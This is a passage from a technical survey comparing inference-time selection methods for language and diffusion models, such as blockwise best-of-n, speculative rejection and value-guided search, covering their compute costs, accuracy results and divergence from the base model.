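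Fine-tuning saved much more compute than changing the block length did in that test. In the transfer experiment described earlier, the fine-tuned model needed eight candidates per block instead of 32, which cuts the generated text by three quarters. The divergence formula explains most of this saving. Fine-tuning had supplied half of the 5 nats without any sampling, so selection had to add only 2.5 nats. That takes about two rounds with eight candidates, while 5 nats takes two rounds with 32. Adding the two parts is an approximation, because the fine-tuned model's log-ratio to the base model should be averaged over the responses that selection produces.

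### Dropping weak candidates early

An operator can also use less compute for best-of-n over complete responses without selecting block by block. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) starts with far more candidates (for example, 5,000) than the GPU could hold at full length. When memory is nearly full, a reward model scores the unfinished responses and the system drops a fixed share of them, lowest scores first. The rest continue until memory fills again. At the end, the system returns the highest-scoring complete response.

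Suppose the memory holds 120 full-length responses and the system starts with 3,840. Memory fills when each response reaches 1/32 of its full length. If the system drops half the candidates each time memory fills, it generates as much text as 420 complete responses, instead of 3,840.

This works only if early scores help predict final ones. Sun and colleagues sampled 1,000 responses to one prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and scored them after 256 tokens. The response that eventually scored highest already ranked well enough that an ideal cut-off, which nobody knows in advance in practice, would have kept it and saved 85.5% of the tokens.

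For one pairing of a Llama model and a reward model, best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match the reward that speculative rejection achieved on one GPU in similar time. GPT-4 Turbo's judgements were less uniform, and the table shows how often it preferred each method's response to the best-of-120 response.

| Base model | Speculative rejection | Best-of-3,840 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 69.4% | 76.1% |
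| Llama-3-8B | 73.6% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 55.5% | 53.4% |

Sun and colleagues attribute the smaller improvement for the Instruct model to its shorter responses, which left time for fewer rounds of rejection.

Speculative rejection scores unfinished text several times, but it never samples new continuations to replace the candidates it drops. The final response is one of the original independent draws, so the single-selection limit on divergence applies. With 5,000 initial candidates, the divergence is at most 7.5 nats, however many rounds of rejection there are. The main results don't include a measured divergence. A wrong score does less damage than in single-path blockwise selection, because many other openings usually survive the same round.

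### Image models

Diffusion models use a fixed number of denoising steps, so it is easy to give each method the same amount of base-model work. Singh and colleagues did this to compare selection after every step (B = 1), selection after longer blocks, and best-of-n. For generating images in a given style, they counted both denoising steps and calls to the reward model as compute.

At equal compute, B = 1 earned more reward than longer blocks but moved the images further from the base model's. This shift was measured by Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images, because KL divergence was too hard to calculate. In a second test, which rewarded small file sizes, longer blocks earned almost the same reward as B = 1 with less than half the estimated KL divergence, before over-optimisation set in.

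The best length also depends on how unusual the desired output is. In a toy experiment with 1,000 denoising steps, Singh and colleagues gradually moved the rewarded region further from the points the base model normally produced. With the same number of candidates, the reward fell sharply for best-of-n and 320-step blocks, but much less for 80-step blocks. With B = 1 the reward stayed high, but the outputs collapsed to almost a single point.

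The reported running times are shorter for longer blocks. The paper gives the same formula for the number of denoising steps in all three methods, but reports 267 seconds per image for best-of-n, 489 for blockwise selection and 1,399 for B = 1. Its text describes blockwise selection as faster than best-of-n, which contradicts these figures.

### Long mathematical reasoning

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before answering, so a block of 32 tokens covers a tiny part of a response. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested blocks of 16 to 16,384 tokens on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Blocks of 4,096 tokens, a quarter of the maximum response length, worked best at all three compute budgets tested, and accuracy declined with shorter blocks.

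Wang and colleagues use a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer to estimate the probability that a small DeepSeek reasoning model will complete an unfinished solution correctly. They use beam search with two continuations per path, rather than single-path blockwise selection. The final answer is chosen by a vote among the finished solutions, weighted by their scores. Keeping only one path gave worse results. They point out that candidates continuing the same text are correlated, which limits their diversity.

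With a budget of 256 responses, the search averaged 45.7% over four competitions, compared with 43.2% for the same weighted vote without search and 39.7% for an ordinary majority vote. Search brought no comparable benefit when the system returned the highest-scoring solution instead of taking a final vote, which matters for blockwise best-of-n because it also has no vote. The scores did help during the search, since choosing blocks at random and keeping the final vote gave lower accuracy.

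The evidence for 4,096 tokens is narrow despite the range of block lengths tested. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so one problem changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. Wang and colleagues also used that competition to choose which version of their scorer to use.

Their compute estimate also leaves out most of the scorer's work. They put the scorer's share at 0.024% of the base model's arithmetic by counting each scorer call as a single token. But the scorer has to process all the text it judges, and here it is as large as the base model, so it roughly doubles the arithmetic. If it re-reads the solution after each of four blocks, it processes 2.5 times as many tokens as the base model generates. The comparison with weighted voting is still fair if the scorer reuses its computation from earlier blocks, because both methods then score the same amount of text. Majority voting needs no scorer,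 so it could use about 512 responses for the same arithmetic. With a 14-billion-parameter base model, the same scorer adds only about 11% to the arithmetic, but the search led majority voting by just 1.4 points with that model.

In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) counted the arithmetic done by both the model and the scorer. They varied how many reasoning steps the model writes between scorer calls, where a step ends at a blank line. The table gives the interval with the highest accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-level problems.

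| Base model | Scorer size | Best interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5 billion | 3 steps |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7 billion | 2 steps |
| Llama-3.2-3B, not specialised in mathematics | 1.5 billion | 1 step |

With the strongest model, scoring every three steps reached about 88% accuracy, while scoring every step reached 87.5% and used four times the compute. Chen and colleagues suggest that a strong model can write several correct steps without supervision, while a weak one needs frequent checks. At very low budgets, scoring every step was often the safer choice. On the harder AIME problems, less frequent scoring tended to do better for all three models once the budget was moderate or large.

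These intervals differ slightly from block lengths. After each selection, Chen and colleagues extend the chosen text along a single path and sample alternatives only for the last step before the next scorer call. With four alternatives, their method generates four steps of text for each step of progress when it scores every step, but only two when it scores every three steps. Longer intervals therefore reduce the amount of text generated. In blockwise best-of-n, longer blocks reduce only the number of scorer calls, so the same intervals may not be best.

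*Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi, 2026) predicts the opposite effect of budget, with frequent scoring winning when compute is plentiful or the problem is hard. Its results on MATH-500 support only the prediction about difficulty.

| Candidates | Problems | Best-of-n | Step-by-step beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
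| 4 | Easy | 88.3% | 85.7% |
| 4 | Hard | 41.2% | 43.8% |
| 32 | Easy | 89.7% | 87.4% |
| 32 | Hard | 55.4% | 63.1% |

They write that step-level scoring wins on both groups at the higher budget, but it loses on the easy problems. They equalised only generated tokens, and the two methods used different scorers, so the comparison is weak evidence about block length. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends step-by-step beam search for hard questions with few candidates and best-of-n for simple tasks with many candidates. This advice fits Chen and colleagues' results at low budgets, but not their results on AIME.

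Other recent work questions whether every step should get the same number of candidates. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) observes that candidate steps are often near-duplicates. Generating four versions of the same step takes four times the computation but adds no real alternatives, so equal token budgets can overstate how much choice short blocks offer. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) tested a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model under a fixed budget. Branching without a scorer reduced its performance, and adding step-level scores greatly improved it. Scores alone also led the system to keep extending promising paths without exploring others. Changing the search rule to account for the remaining budget corrected this.

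Wang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Krasniqi and colleagues don't report KL divergence from the base model in their main results. This may matter little for a mathematics problem with a known answer, since a correct solution is useful even if the base model rarely writes it. But a learned scorer can overrate wrong reasoning, and *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) treats this as a central problem for step-level search.

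In Wang and colleagues' experiment, with 128 paths, two continuations per path and a response of 16,384 tokens, the crude upper limit on beam search's divergence from the base model is 7.6 nats for 4,096-token blocks and 715 nats for 16-token blocks. The true values may be far lower, and we can't tell from accuracy at equal compute how much they differ.
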